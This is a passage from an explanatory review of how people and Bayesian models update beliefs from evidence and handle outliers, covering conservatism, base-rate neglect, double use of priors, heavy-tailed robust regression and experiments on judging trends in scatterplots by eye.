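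Such an agent can never become certain. Suppose 60% of the beads in one box are blue, 60% in the other are green, and c is 0.51, the value the researchers used. However many blue beads the agent drew in a row, it would be no more than 85% sure that it was drawing from the mostly blue box.

In two online studies, people behaved much as the model predicted. Recent beads influenced them more than earlier ones, and they changed their beliefs more after a bead that contradicted their current belief than after one that supported it. By the same logic, a spurious sample would distort a person's beliefs most when it was the latest thing they had seen, and its influence would fade as more data came in.

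Ashinoff and colleagues found some support for the idea that people discount their priors because they remember them imprecisely. If someone remembers only roughly what they believed a moment ago, giving that belief less weight is reasonable. In the normal model, an imprecise memory of the prior acts like a larger τ.

How people receive the prior also matters. Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, used the fact that a prior is mathematically equivalent to earlier evidence. A prior of 80% that a project will fail has the same effect as starting at 50% and getting a negative report from a source that is right 80% of the time. When the researchers replaced the prior with such a report and showed it together with the new evidence, base-rate neglect disappeared for the numbers in a classic problem by Kahneman and Tversky.

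People still made larger errors when the reports were very accurate or differed a lot in accuracy. If a report with 85% accuracy predicts failure and one with 80% accuracy predicts success, the chance of success is 41%. If the accuracies are 97% and 92%, the gap is still five points, but the chance of success falls to 26%. People didn't fully appreciate how much more informative the better report was in the second case.

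Like Agranov and Reshidi's successful treatment, the grey dots in Koonchanok and colleagues' experiment showed each participant's belief as a sample beside the real sample. This may have helped people remember and use their priors. People who see a surprising chart without such a reminder may be more easily swayed by it.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Conservatism is so common in urn experiments partly because researchers have mostly used strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler tested a much wider range of evidence strengths in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024). Their 500 participants saw one card from one of two equally likely decks. In the main version, spades might make up 51% of one deck and 49% of the other, or 95% and 5%.

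The researchers summarised the answers with a curve in which people, on average, treated evidence of true strength S as though its strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. The table shows what this implies for four cards, where c is perceived strength divided by true strength.

| Correct probability after seeing the card | Probability implied by the curve | c |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
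| 70% | 68% | 0.92 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

People treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was and underweighted strong evidence. On the curve, the change from overweighting to underweighting comes where the correct answer is about 64%. The pattern held in a second experiment that also varied the prior, and base-rate neglect there was modest.

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way the evidence points but can only roughly estimate how strong it is. Because they know their estimate is rough, they pull it toward a typical strength, so weak evidence seems stronger than it is and strong evidence seems weaker.

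The same thing happened when the researchers asked 500 basketball fans to predict the winner of an imaginary game. Fans made too much of a basket in the first quarter, which is weak evidence of who will win, and too little of one in the fourth quarter, which is much stronger evidence. Betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern. Prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved too much when the options were months from expiring. In the last two weeks before expiry, when news was most informative, they moved by the right amount or too little.

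An extreme sample is usually strong evidence if taken at face value. In the name-length example, a sample slope of 0.8 is about 167 times as probable if the true slope is 0.8 as if it is zero. A sample slope of 0.1 is only 1.08 times as probable if the true slope is 0.1 as if it is zero. If people treat slopes as they treat cards, they will overreact to weak trends and underreact to strong ones. They would then resist extreme spurious samples without suspecting anything, but they would resist an equally strong real relationship just as much.

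This pattern may not carry over from urn problems to scatterplots. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts overreaction in complex environments and when evidence is noisy. A slope can take any value, while an urn problem has only two possible answers, so the model gives a reason to expect more overreaction to scatterplots. But Koonchanok and colleagues' participants reacted less than the informed agent, even though many of their samples were small and noisy.

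### Seeing the relationship one expects

People in an urn experiment agree on the color of each chip they see. A correlation is harder to judge, so people's beliefs can affect what they think the data show.

Jennings, Amabile and Ross compared judgements based on data with judgements based on theory in *Informal covariation assessment* (2013, first published in 1982). When people had no theory about the material, such as lists of number pairs, they saw little relationship unless the correlation was strong. When they had a theory but no data, for example about whether people who are dishonest in one situation are dishonest in another, they expected strong relationships. People without a theory may therefore overlook a moderate correlation in a small sample, whether it is real or spurious, while people with one may believe in a relationship with almost no data.

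In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate the correlation in scatterplots of meaningful pairs, such as environmental regulations and air quality, and in the same plots with the axes labelled only X and Y. People who believed that two variables were strongly related overestimated the correlation by about 0.1, and people who believed that they were unrelated underestimated it by about as much.

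The question was about the dots on the screen, so beliefs about air quality should not have affected people's answers. They did, but the effect was fairly small. In the spurious name sample, where the slope and the correlation are both 0.79, reading the slope as 0.69 would lower the informed agent's estimate by only 0.04, because the data have a weight of 0.39.

Belief may have more influence on which pattern people mention at all. Wang and colleagues labelled nine scatterplots, in which trends and clusters were about equally noticeable, with different variable names for different viewers. In the online experiment, 89% of the main observations were about a trend when at least one pair of variables had an obvious causal link, such as study time and grades, compared with 31% when no pair did.

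Outliers were the main observation in 22% of the answers from viewers without a strong causal belief. Among viewers who expected a causal link, trends and clusters made up 98% of the main observations, leaving at most 2% for outliers. A person who expects a trend may therefore be more likely to overlook the single point that produces it. However, the answers show only what people chose to report, and someone who saw an outlier might have thought the trend was more worth mentioning.

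The belief also had to match the layout of the chart. One plot showed grades against coffee consumption, with colours marking whether students drank alcohol on weekdays. Most people believe that weekday drinking harms grades, and 12 of the 20 main observations were about the coloured clusters instead of the trend. So strong beliefs draw attention to whatever part of a chart bears on them, which may not be the trend.

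### Using the same belief twice

An answer that leans toward the prior isn't necessarily biased, because Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. People make an error when they use a belief to decide what the data show and then combine that reading with the same belief as though the reading were independent evidence.

The normal model shows the effect. An agent that uses its prior once estimates w·x + (1−w)·m. Suppose it instead takes this answer as its reading of the sample, then updates again:

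estimate = w·[w·x + (1−w)·m] + (1−w)·m = w²·x + (1−w²)·m

In the name-length example, the weight on the data falls from 0.39 to 0.15 and the estimate falls from 0.31 to 0.12. The new estimate is closer to the truth only because the prior happens to be centred on the true slope, which is zero. With a wrong prior, the same procedure would keep the agent's estimate further from the truth.

Double use is easier to recognise as an error when the data contain no information. A chart that is equally probable whether or not two symptoms are linked should not change anyone's belief about the link. But suppose one doctor is 80% sure of a link, another is 80% sure there is none, and each reads the chart as supporting their own view by a factor of three. Each doctor then becomes 92% sure of the view they started with.

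Using a belief to judge data isn't an error. If someone sees a scatterplot for half a second, their best guess about its correlation should lean toward what they expected. Likewise, the agent that suspected a sample was worthless used its prior to decide how suspicious to be. But it calculated the chance that the sample was worthless and estimated the slope in one step, so it counted the prior once. It would have counted the prior twice if it had first decided that the sample was bad, then treated another bad sample as further support for its belief.

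Lord, Ross and Lepper made the same distinction in their death-penalty experiment. They accepted that people may reasonably think better of a study that agrees with what they already believe, but they considered it an error to then use that favourable opinion of the study to strengthen the belief.

The order of events in the experiment fits this account. Benjamin describes how participants first read a short, plain summary of a study's result, and both supporters and opponents reported moving toward it. When they then read a detailed description of the study, with criticisms and replies, those who disagreed with the result went back to their earlier views. The details gave them more to interpret than the summary had. This evidence is only suggestive, because it relies on people's own reports of how their views changed.

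More data may not correct the error. Rabin and Schrag modelled a person who misreads evidence against their current belief as evidence for it with probability q, and who otherwise follows Bayes' rule. Suppose each piece of evidence points to the truth with probability θ, and the person currently believes something false. They see support for the false belief with probability (1−θ) + qθ, and evidence against it with probability θ(1−q). On average, their confidence in the false belief grows if

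q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

A person who misreads enough of the evidence against their belief can end up certain of something false, even after unlimited evidence. This takes less misreading when each piece of evidence is weak. If each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth (θ = 0.6), misreading just over one in six contrary pieces is enough. If the chance is 80% (θ = 0.8), it takes more than three in eight.

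### Telling the two apart

Comparing people's beliefs before and after they see a chart shows how far the beliefs moved, but it can't show whether people used their prior twice. Karduni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement through uncertainty visualizations*, had people draw a line for the relationship they thought most likely and a cone around it for their uncertainty, both before and after seeing a scatterplot. They compared the changes with those of a Bayesian model. This kind of comparison can't distinguish between causes that produce the same change. In the name-length example, an agent that used its prior twice would give the same estimates as a conservative agent with c = 0.28, or as an agent that used a much narrower prior (τ = 0.11) once.

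Urn experiments help because nobody needs to interpret the evidence. Conservatism alone would reduce the effect of every chip equally. If people counted a belief twice, they would respond more to chips that supported it than to chips that contradicted it. Pitz, Downing and Reinhold found this difference in 1967. After a single chip that contradicted their belief, many of their participants didn't change their answer, or even became more confident.

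More recent results are mixed. Charness and Dave found that people overreacted to supporting evidence and underreacted to contrary evidence, but two similar experiments found no clear difference. Base-rate neglect complicates the comparison because it has the opposite effect, making people move further after contrary evidence. Benjamin separates the two effects by letting c differ between supporting and contrary evidence and using d to capture base-rate neglect.

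A later experiment by Pitz suggests that commitment to earlier answers is part of the explanation. When people could no longer see their previous answer, the difference in how they responded to supporting and contrary evidence almost disappeared. In the scatterplot experiment, people's first answers stayed in view as grey dots, which may have made people reluctant to change their answers. However, another urn experiment found that people reached nearly the same conclusions whether they answered after every chip or only at the end.

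For scatterplots, the method of Xiong and colleagues comes closest to addressing the problem, because it compares the correlations people report seeing in the same points with and without meaningful labels. It can show whether a belief distorts people's reading of the data, but not what they do with that reading afterwards. They might recognise that it leans toward their expectations and so change their beliefs less.

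A full test would record what people believe before seeing the chart, the correlation they see in it, the correlation they see in the same chart without labels, and what they believe afterwards. If the final belief follows from the prior and the unlabelled reading, people used their prior once. If it follows only from the prior and the labelled reading, which the prior has already distorted, they used it twice. Koonchanok and colleagues didn't ask what correlation people saw, so in their data a participant who misread a surprising chart can look the same as one who read it correctly but didn't trust it.

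## How a Bayesian model can discount an outlier

An agent that assumes normal errors can't discount the 21-letter surname in the first sample of names, even if it has a good prior. To do that, it has to change what it assumes about the errors.

### Why a prior is not enough

Suppose someone measures a single quantity six times and gets 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5. The first five average 1.5. If the errors are normal with a variance of 1, an agent with a flat prior takes the average of all six, 5.5, which isn't close to any of the measurements. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review fifty years of work on such conflicts in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, and note that models built on normal distributions typically produce this kind of compromise.

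Giving the agent a normal prior centred on 0, also with a variance of 1, has the same effect as adding a seventh measurement of 0, so the estimate falls only to 33/7, or about 4.7. Even a prior centred on 1.5, exactly where the five good measurements lie, gives an estimate of 4.9, which is still far too high.

A prior centred on 0 would bring the estimate down to 1.5 if its standard deviation were 0.25, which would give it as much weight as 16 measurements. But that prior would also badly distort the estimate when nothing was wrong with the data. With only the five good measurements, the estimate would be 0.36.

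If a model assumes normal errors, the measurement that most deserves suspicion supplies by far the strongest evidence, because a normal curve falls extremely steeply far from its centre. For example, a measurement of 25.5 is about 72 billion times as probable if the true value is 1 as it is if the true value is 0, just because 1 is slightly closer.

### A separate error variance for each point

An agent that knew the error variance of every measurement would weight each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. In 1961, the statistician Bruno de Finetti suggested that a model could discount outliers by treating these variances as unknown. Most measurements are probably about as precise as usual, but any of them could be much less precise, and a measurement's position gives some indication of which kind it is.

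To turn this into a formula, suppose that the precision of each point varies around 1 according to a gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't be negative. A number ν (nu) controls how much the precision varies. Averaging the normal curves for all the possible precisions gives Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When ν is small, this distribution is heavy-tailed, and as ν grows it approaches the normal curve. Once the agent sees that a point lies at a distance r from the centre, it expects the point's precision to be

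weight = (ν + 1) / (ν + r²)

The point's pull on the estimate is this weight multiplied by the distance. With normal errors, the weight is always 1, so the pull equals the distance. The table shows what happens with four degrees of freedom.

| Distance from the centre | Weight | Pull on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.009 | 0.21 |

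A point's pull on the estimate is strongest at a distance of √ν from the centre, which is 2 here, and then fades. A point 24 units away pulls less than one 1 unit away. The weights depend on each point's distance from the centre, which the agent doesn't know yet, so it has to estimate the weights and the centre together. A simple method is to guess the centre, calculate the weights, take the weighted average as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing.

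Suppose the last of the six measurements increases from 2 to 25.5. With four degrees of freedom and a flat prior, this method's estimate first rises from 1.62 to 1.82, because a moderately high measurement may well be sound. It then falls, reaching 1.56 when the measurement is 25.5. The plain average rises from 1.58 to 5.5 over the same range.

Box and Tiao proposed a simpler model in 1968, which Desgagné and Gagnon (2016) describe in *Bayesian Robustness to Outliers in Linear Regression and Ratio Estimation* as the first robust Bayesian regression. In this model, most points have normal errors with a small variance, and the rest, the bad points, have normal errors with a large one. An agent can then calculate the probability that a particular point is bad, much as the doubting agent did for a whole sample. However, an outlier's pull eventually starts growing again with distance, because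 its weight never falls to zero. If the errors of bad points have a standard deviation ten times that of ordinary points, even the most distant outlier keeps a hundredth of an ordinary point's weight.

### Which source the agent rejects

In 1973, the statistician Philip Dawid worked out when an agent will ignore an outlier completely as it moves further away. The tails of the error distribution must be so flat that a very distant point is almost equally probable under every value that the agent's other information leaves open. The distribution based on that other information must also have lighter tails than the error distribution. The Cauchy distribution (the t-distribution with one degree of freedom) has tails that are flat enough. Under Cauchy errors, a measurement of 25.5 is only 1.08 times as probable if the true value is 1 as it is if the true value is 0, so the agent learns almost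 nothing about which is right.

Dawid also noticed that the result works in both directions. The posterior comes from multiplying the curve for the prior by the curve for the data, and both enter the product in the same way. When the two curves are far apart, the one with the heavier tails loses its influence, so the agent rejects the measurement if the errors have the heavier tails and rejects the prior if the prior does.

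The next table gives the posterior mean for an agent that has a prior centred on 0 and sees a single measurement. Each normal curve has a standard deviation of 1. A Cauchy curve has no standard deviation because its tails are too heavy, but the Cauchy curves used here have a comparable width.

| Measurement | Normal prior, normal errors | Normal prior, Cauchy errors | Cauchy prior, normal errors |
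|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.71 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.35 | 5.65 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 0.17 | 11.83 |

For a measurement of 1, all three agents roughly agree. For a measurement of 6, the agent with a normal prior and normal errors estimates 3, which is three standard deviations from both the measurement and the centre of the prior. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, calls this kind of answer an undesirable compromise, since neither the prior nor the measurement supports it. The agent with Cauchy errors stays close to its prior, and the agent with the Cauchy prior stays close to the measurement.

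If both curves are Cauchy, the posterior mean is again 3, but the posterior has two peaks, near 0.2 and 5.8, with a dip between them. The agent concludes that one of its two sources is badly wrong but cannot tell which. A summary of its beliefs should give both peaks, because the mean is less plausible than the values near either peak.

When an agent chooses the tails of its distributions, it therefore chooses which source it would doubt first. The variances normally determine how much weight each source receives. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006) explain in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* that when sources conflict, the thickness of the tails matters instead. They measure it by "credence", a term O'Hagan had introduced earlier, which is higher when the tails fall faster. A t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom has a credence of ν + 1, and a normal distribution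 has infinite credence. When several sources agree, their credences add up, which is why the five measurements near 1.5 prevail over the one at 25.5, although all six have the same error distribution.

An agent that assumes heavy tails only for its errors may discount one bad measurement, but it may also discount a good sample that contradicts its prior. Suppose an agent combines the normal prior from the table with Cauchy errors and takes seven measurements, all exactly 10. Its estimate is about 1.7. The prior has infinite credence, while the measurements have a combined credence of only 14 however well they agree, so the agent treats all seven as gross errors. It would have estimated 8.75 with normal errors, and almost exactly 10 with a Cauchy prior and Cauchy errors.

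Heavy-tailed priors also have limits. Gagnon assumes that the data are trustworthy and asks which priors an agent will abandon when they conflict with the data. A t-distributed prior works fairly well when its centre is in the wrong place, but fails when it is far too narrow. As its width shrinks, a t-distribution concentrates nearly all its probability at the centre, and its heavy tails no longer help. For such overconfident priors, Gagnon proposes a curve that looks like a normal distribution in the middle and has flat tails.

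### One point on a regression line

In a regression, the influence of a point also depends on its horizontal position. When the errors are normal and the prior is flat, raising one y-value by a single unit changes the slope by

(x − x̄) / S

where x̄ is the average of the x-values and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Points near the middle hardly affect the slope, and points at the ends affect it most.

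*Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) shows how a Bayesian model can discount an outlier, using 20 simulated points at x = 1, 2, …, 20. The true slope is 1, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The last point is 9.5 above the mean of x, and the squared deviations of x sum to 665. In a model that assumes normal errors, each unit added to that point's y-value therefore raises the estimated slope by 9.5/665, or 1/70. Raising the point by 70 adds 1 to the slope, roughly doubling it. When Gagnon used t-distributed errors in the model instead, the estimated slope barely changed.

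Gagnon proves that this holds generally. As outliers move further and further from the line, the posterior approaches a limit that no longer depends on where they are. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The error distribution is symmetric, falls steadily from its centre and has heavy tails, such as those of a t-distribution.
2. The prior has thin enough tails, as a normal prior does, and agrees with the trend in the bulk of the data.
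3. Outliers make up less than 1/(ν + 1) of the points.

An analyst can choose the first two, although nobody can guarantee in advance that a prior will agree with the data. The third depends on the data and seems to be a real limit. With ten degrees of freedom, the model should handle outliers in up to one eleventh of the points. When Gagnon raised the last three of the 20 points together, the estimate under that model climbed much as it did under normal errors.

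Each rejected outlier still multiplies the posterior by σ^ν, where σ is the typical size of the errors. This makes large values of σ more plausible, so the agent becomes less sure of the slope. Andrade and O'Hagan had already found the same partial rejection in a simpler setting, where the agent was estimating only the size of the errors.

Gagnon and Hayashi (2022), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, measured the effect using simulated data of the same kind. They compared the posterior when the last point was infinitely far away with the posterior when that point was deleted. Each pair in the table gives the number with that point first, then the number without it.

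| Degrees of freedom | Limit on the share of outliers | Estimated slope | Standard deviation of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.039 and 1.039 | 0.037 and 0.035 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.030 and 1.034 | 0.045 and 0.038 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.022 and 1.027 | 0.072 and 0.040 |

The outlier barely changes the estimated slope, but it increases the uncertainty. An infinitely distant outlier increases the standard deviation by 80% with ten degrees of freedom and by 18% with four.

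One degree of freedom looks best in the table, but heavy-tailed errors make estimates less precise when there are no outliers, because the agent discounts some sound points that happen to lie far from the line. Gagnon and Desgagné (2026), in *Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers*, put the efficiency of the model with four degrees of freedom at around 90%. When errors are normal, its estimate from 100 points is therefore about as precise as the normal model's estimate from 90. Gagnon and Hayashi consider about four degrees of freedom a suitable compromise. Heavy-tailed models also take more computation, because the posterior no longer has a simple formula.

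Some error distributions have heavier tails than any t-distribution. Desgagné introduced one that matches the normal curve in the middle. A model that uses it can handle outliers in up to half the data, and its posterior approaches exactly what it would have been without them. For lines that must pass through the origin, Desgagné and Gagnon proved that the sound points only have to outnumber the outliers that pull the slope up and, separately, those that pull it down. Out of 25 points, the model can therefore reject 16 outliers if eight pull each way, but only 12 if they all pull the same way.

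Assuming heavy-tailed errors improves the slope estimate for the name sample with the 21-letter surname. If agents know that surnames typically fall within about a letter of the line and assume normal errors, a flat-prior agent estimates a slope of 1.5, and the informed agent, whose prior is centred on the truth, still estimates about 0.8. A flat-prior agent that assumes t-distributed errors with four degrees of freedom gives the person with the 21-letter surname about a fortieth of an ordinary person's weight. Its most probable slope is 0.07, which is much closer to the truth even though it has no prior knowledge of the slope.

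The seventh person, though, is close to the limit beyond which rejection is no longer guaranteed. A point's leverage is how far the fitted line rises at that point when its y-value rises by one unit. It equals 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S, where n is the number of points. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (Hayashi, 2020) guarantees rejection only for outliers with leverage below one half. The last of Gagnon's 20 points has a leverage of 0.19. The seventh person in the name sample has a leverage of 0.46, and a first name of ten letters instead of nine would have raised it to 0.57.

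Gagnon's later proof has no such limit, but a point with an extreme x-value must lie further from the trend before the agent discounts it. This is because a line can reach a point far to the right by tilting only slightly and still pass close to all the others, so no point looks like an outlier. A single person with a 60-letter first name could determine the slope this way.

### Many outliers nearby

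These proofs concern outliers that move off to infinity, but real outliers are often only moderately far from the other data. Gagnon and Desgagné give an example from an experiment that timed rats getting through a box after different numbers of electric shocks. Several points lie well above the trend in the rest of the data, but not dramatically so. Assuming normal errors gives an estimated slope of −0.61. Tukey's biweight estimator, a widely used non-Bayesian method, follows the majority of the points and gives a slope of about −0.41. The outliers still had considerable influence on the line from the Bayesian model with Desgagné's very heavy tails, which in theory should have rejected them.

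Tukey's method gives no weight to a point more than 4.685 typical errors from the line, because the penalty for missing a point stops growing there. A Bayesian error distribution must have a total area of 1, so its tails have to keep falling, and an outlier's weight can approach zero but never reach it. This hardly matters for very distant outliers, but the small weights add up when there are many outliers closer to the line.

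A t-distribution with about one degree of freedom matched Tukey's method on the rat data, which surprised the researchers. They doubt that many analysts would have tried it, because it is so inefficient on clean data. It also didn't solve the problem in their second example, which had 55 insurance payments, two of them outliers, and 20 unknown quantities to estimate. There, the outliers influenced the t models even more than they did the very heavy-tailed model. One of the quantities was a multiplier for payments made five years after an accident. Tukey's method put it at 1.31 and the very heavy-tailed model at 1.09, a large difference for a company deciding how much money to keep in reserve.

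Gagnon and Desgagné's remedy is generalised Bayesian updating, a framework that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published in 2016. It replaces the likelihood with any suitable measure of how badly a value θ fits the data x:

posterior ∝ exp(−loss(θ, x)) × prior

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". With the usual choice of loss, the formula is Bayes' rule, but an agent can also use Tukey's penalty. On the rat data, Tukey's penalty gave a slope of −0.41 with a 95% range from −0.49 to −0.34, similar to the result of deleting the outliers and assuming normal errors.

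The framework has some drawbacks. The researchers had to estimate the typical size of the errors separately and then narrow the posterior, which would otherwise have given ranges about 2.2 times too wide. The framework also requires a proper prior, one whose total probability is 1. An agent with a flat prior over the whole number line can't use Tukey's penalty, because the penalty is level far from the data and the posterior would have an infinite area.

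### What discounting outliers cannot do

None of these methods protects an agent from a misleading sample that has no outliers. In the second name sample, replacing normal errors with t-distributed errors with four degrees of freedom, again with a typical scatter of one letter, raises the flat-prior agent's most probable slope from 0.79 to 0.83. The model gives slightly less weight to the person with a three-letter first name and a seven-letter surname, because that surname is longer than the trend predicts, and the other people's data fit a steeper line.

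A heavy-tailed prior is even worse in this situation because it shrinks moderate results but barely changes extreme ones, which is appropriate only when the extreme result is real. If the measurement of 6 in the earlier table came from a spurious sample and the true value was 0, the normal prior would have halved the error, while the Cauchy prior would have removed about 6% of it.

Koonchanok and colleagues did not deliberately add outliers to the samples in their experiment, so giving both agents heavy-tailed errors would probably have made them slightly less efficient and done little to reduce their sensitivity to extreme samples.

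Discounting can also remove the most informative observations, as it may in the rat data. Gagnon and Desgagné note that the times seem to follow a curve at first and then a straight line, though not every point fits this pattern. If the curve is real, the points that Tukey's method ignores are the only evidence of how the first few shocks affect a rat. The researchers suggest that a robust line may be most useful as a reason to recheck the points it leaves out, and perhaps to fit a more complicated model.

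The same risk arises whenever rare, large values are part of what someone wants to estimate. Heavy-tailed models of this kind assume that errors are symmetric, so they treat an extreme value on one side as weak evidence about the centre. Suppose the six numbers 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5 were insurance claims in thousands of dollars instead of measurements. The claim for 25.5 would be as real as the others, and the average cost of a claim would depend heavily on how often such claims occur, so an insurer that set aside 1.56 for each claim would soon run out of money.

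## How people draw a trend through data that contain outliers

A statistician can choose an error distribution that discounts outliers, but someone looking at a scatterplot has to decide by eye which points belong to the trend. Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2022), in *Outlier Detection and Rejection in Scatterplots*, tested how well people do this at a glance. Their charts had no labels, so beliefs about the variables could not affect people's judgments.

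### Three experiments with flashed scatterplots

Thirty people took part, ten in each experiment, all with at least a master's degree. Each person judged 400 scatterplots, each with 18 dots. A plot stayed on the screen for a tenth of a second, too briefly for the person to look around it. Most of the dots were scattered around a line with a slope of 0.25 or 0.5, upward or downward. The errors were normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a chart one unit wide. In many plots, the researchers placed one to four of the dots around a second line with a different slope. These outliers were never among the six dots in the middle.

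The experiments differed in what participants knew and did:

1. In Experiment 1, the researchers didn't mention outliers. Participants said whether the trend went up or down, then rotated a line on the screen to fit the dots.
2. In Experiment 2, participants did the same tasks, but the researchers warned them about outliers and asked them to leave these out.
3. In Experiment 3, participants first said whether they had seen any outliers, then fitted the line to the remaining dots.

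The researchers measured the pull of the outliers by comparing the slopes people chose for plots with and without outliers. A positive pull means the line tilted toward the outliers.

### Why people's lines are too steep

Even without outliers, people's lines were steeper than the ordinary best-fitting line, which minimises the squared vertical distances to the points. Deming regression described them better. It minimises the squared perpendicular distances, measured at right angles to the line. For a line y = a + bx, it looks for the values of a and b that make this sum as small as possible:

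sum of (y − a − bx)² / (1 + b²)

Dividing by 1 + b² favours steep lines. Ordinary regression assumes that all the error is in y, while this form of Deming regression assumes equal errors in x and y, which is reasonable for someone looking at dots without labels. *Beware of Validation by Eye* (Braun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also found that people judge trend lines by perpendicular distances.

In the experiment's steeper plots, an ordinary slope of 0.5 corresponds to a Deming slope of about 0.54. The gap is larger when the points are more scattered. In the spurious name sample, the ordinary slope is 0.79 and the Deming slope is 1, if both axes of the chart have the same scale. So someone who sees the Deming slope will judge a spurious trend to be even steeper than its ordinary slope, regardless of any prior.

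### When nobody mentions the outliers

In Experiment 1, outliers pulled people's lines further when there were more of them and when they lay farther from the main trend. Ciccione and colleagues compared this pull with the pull on a Deming line fitted to all 18 dots. The Deming line's shifts accounted for 91% of the variation between conditions, and on average people's lines moved almost exactly as far as the Deming line did. So people gave an outlier as much weight as any other dot, much as a flat-prior agent does when it assumes normal errors.

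Outliers also made people worse at saying whether the trend went up or down, especially when the main trend was shallow. In shallow plots, a single distant outlier raised the typical response time from 478 to 550 milliseconds. Each outlier added about 20 milliseconds even after the researchers allowed for its effect on the overall slope. By contrast, *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, an online study of 3,943 people, found no clear effect of the number of dots on response times. People apparently take in an ordinary cloud of dots all at once, but outliers slow them down, even when they give the outliers full weight.

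Deming regression doesn't always resist outliers better than ordinary regression, though Ciccione and colleagues mention that many people think it does slightly better. In the name sample with the 21-letter surname, the ordinary slope is 1.5 and the Deming slope is 3.7.

### When people try to ignore them

The warning in Experiment 2 did not clearly change how often people got the direction of the trend right, but it did reduce how much the outliers pulled their lines. The pull was smaller still in Experiment 3. The overall difference between the three experiments just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), which isn't surprising with ten people in each. How much the instructions helped clearly depended on how far away the outliers were.

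For each plot, the researchers divided the most extreme dot's perpendicular distance from the Deming line by 0.1, the standard deviation of the errors. The table shows how the pull changed with this standardised distance.

| Distance of the most extreme dot | No mention of outliers | Request to ignore outliers | Detection first, then the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.4 | Pull grows | Pull grows about as much | Pull grows about as much |
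| About 2.8 | Still growing | At its peak | At its peak |
| Above 3.6 | Still growing | Past its peak | No measurable pull |

People can therefore reject an extreme outlier after a single glimpse, but in these experiments they rejected it completely only when they had to look for outliers first. When the outlier's distance was below about 2.4, the instructions made no detectable difference.

### Detecting an outlier and rejecting it

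In Experiment 3, people reported an outlier in about 65% of the plots where the researchers had added one, but also in 40% to 50% of the plots without an added outlier. Many of these false alarms were reasonable, because when 18 points scatter normally around a line, there is a 57% chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations above or below it.

The distance of the most extreme dot predicted people's answers better than the number of outliers the researchers had planted. People reported an outlier in 15% of plots when this distance was about 0.8 and in nearly all plots when it was above 3. They were slowest to answer when it was around 2, which suggests that this was roughly their threshold for reporting an outlier.

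Ciccione and colleagues compared eight versions of a model based on this idea. In the best one, the viewer fits a line to all the dots, measures each dot's distance from it, and compares the largest distance with the noise typical of the whole experiment. They think vision does something that gives similar results, not that people do this arithmetic.

This model can't be right for every chart, because an outlier may pull the line so close that the outlier no longer stands out from it. In the name sample, the Deming line passes within a quarter of a letter of the person with the 21-letter surname. The person furthest from the line has an eight-letter first name and an ordinary seven-letter surname. A viewer who followed the model would pick that person as the outlier, but most people would surely pick the one with the 21-letter surname. An outlier is less likely to pull the line this close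 among 18 dots than among seven.

The researchers also tested whether an outlier still affects people who have noticed it. They looked at plots with one planted outlier, where that dot was the most extreme and the participant had reported an outlier. People's lines still tilted toward the outlier when its standardised distance was 2 or less, but the researchers found no measurable tilt at greater distances. They conclude that people don't always reject an outlier they detect, and that fitting a line by eye may be partly beyond conscious control.

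That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The first result comes from only 50 trials, and participants said only whether they had seen an outlier, not which dot it was. With so many false alarms, some participants were probably guessing or had a different dot in mind. The pull was also greatest at a distance of about 2.8, where people detected about 90% of outliers, but some of those plots had several outliers, so people may have rejected one and kept the rest.

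If people do detect outliers better than they reject them, software could help them with the rejecting. The researchers suggest that charts could show the trend line with and without the suspicious points, or let viewers select points and watch the line change as they remove them.

### Comparison with a Bayesian outlier model

Ciccione and colleagues also compared people with a Bayesian method that Chaloner and Brant published in 1988. For each dot, the method gives the posterior probability that the dot's error is larger than a chosen threshold, here two standard deviations. The researchers ran 1,000 rounds for each plot, leaving out dots at random according to these probabilities, so a dot with an 80% chance of being an outlier was missing from about 800 rounds. They fitted a Deming line to the remaining dots in each round and used the median slope as the model's answer.

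Outliers' pull on the model's line stopped growing at a standardised distance of about 2.8, as it did for people in Experiments 2 and 3. Beyond that distance, people's bias fell, while the model's stayed roughly level. The researchers describe the model as optimal but conclude that it cannot sharply reject obvious outliers.

They suggest that this is because the model estimated the noise separately for each plot, so several distant outliers raised its noise estimate, which made each outlier less unusual. People had seen many plots with the same amount of noise and could use what they had learned. A Bayesian agent could also learn from earlier plots by using them to form a prior for the noise.

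Chaloner and Brant's method also assumes normal errors. An agent that assumed heavy-tailed errors would have behaved more like the people who tried to ignore outliers, because very distant points lose their influence on its estimate. A warning about outliers is information about how the errors are distributed, so a Bayesian agent should respond to it too. The participants in Experiment 1 had no warning, so they had less reason than the others to assume that some dots didn't belong.

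### Studies in which outliers counted for less

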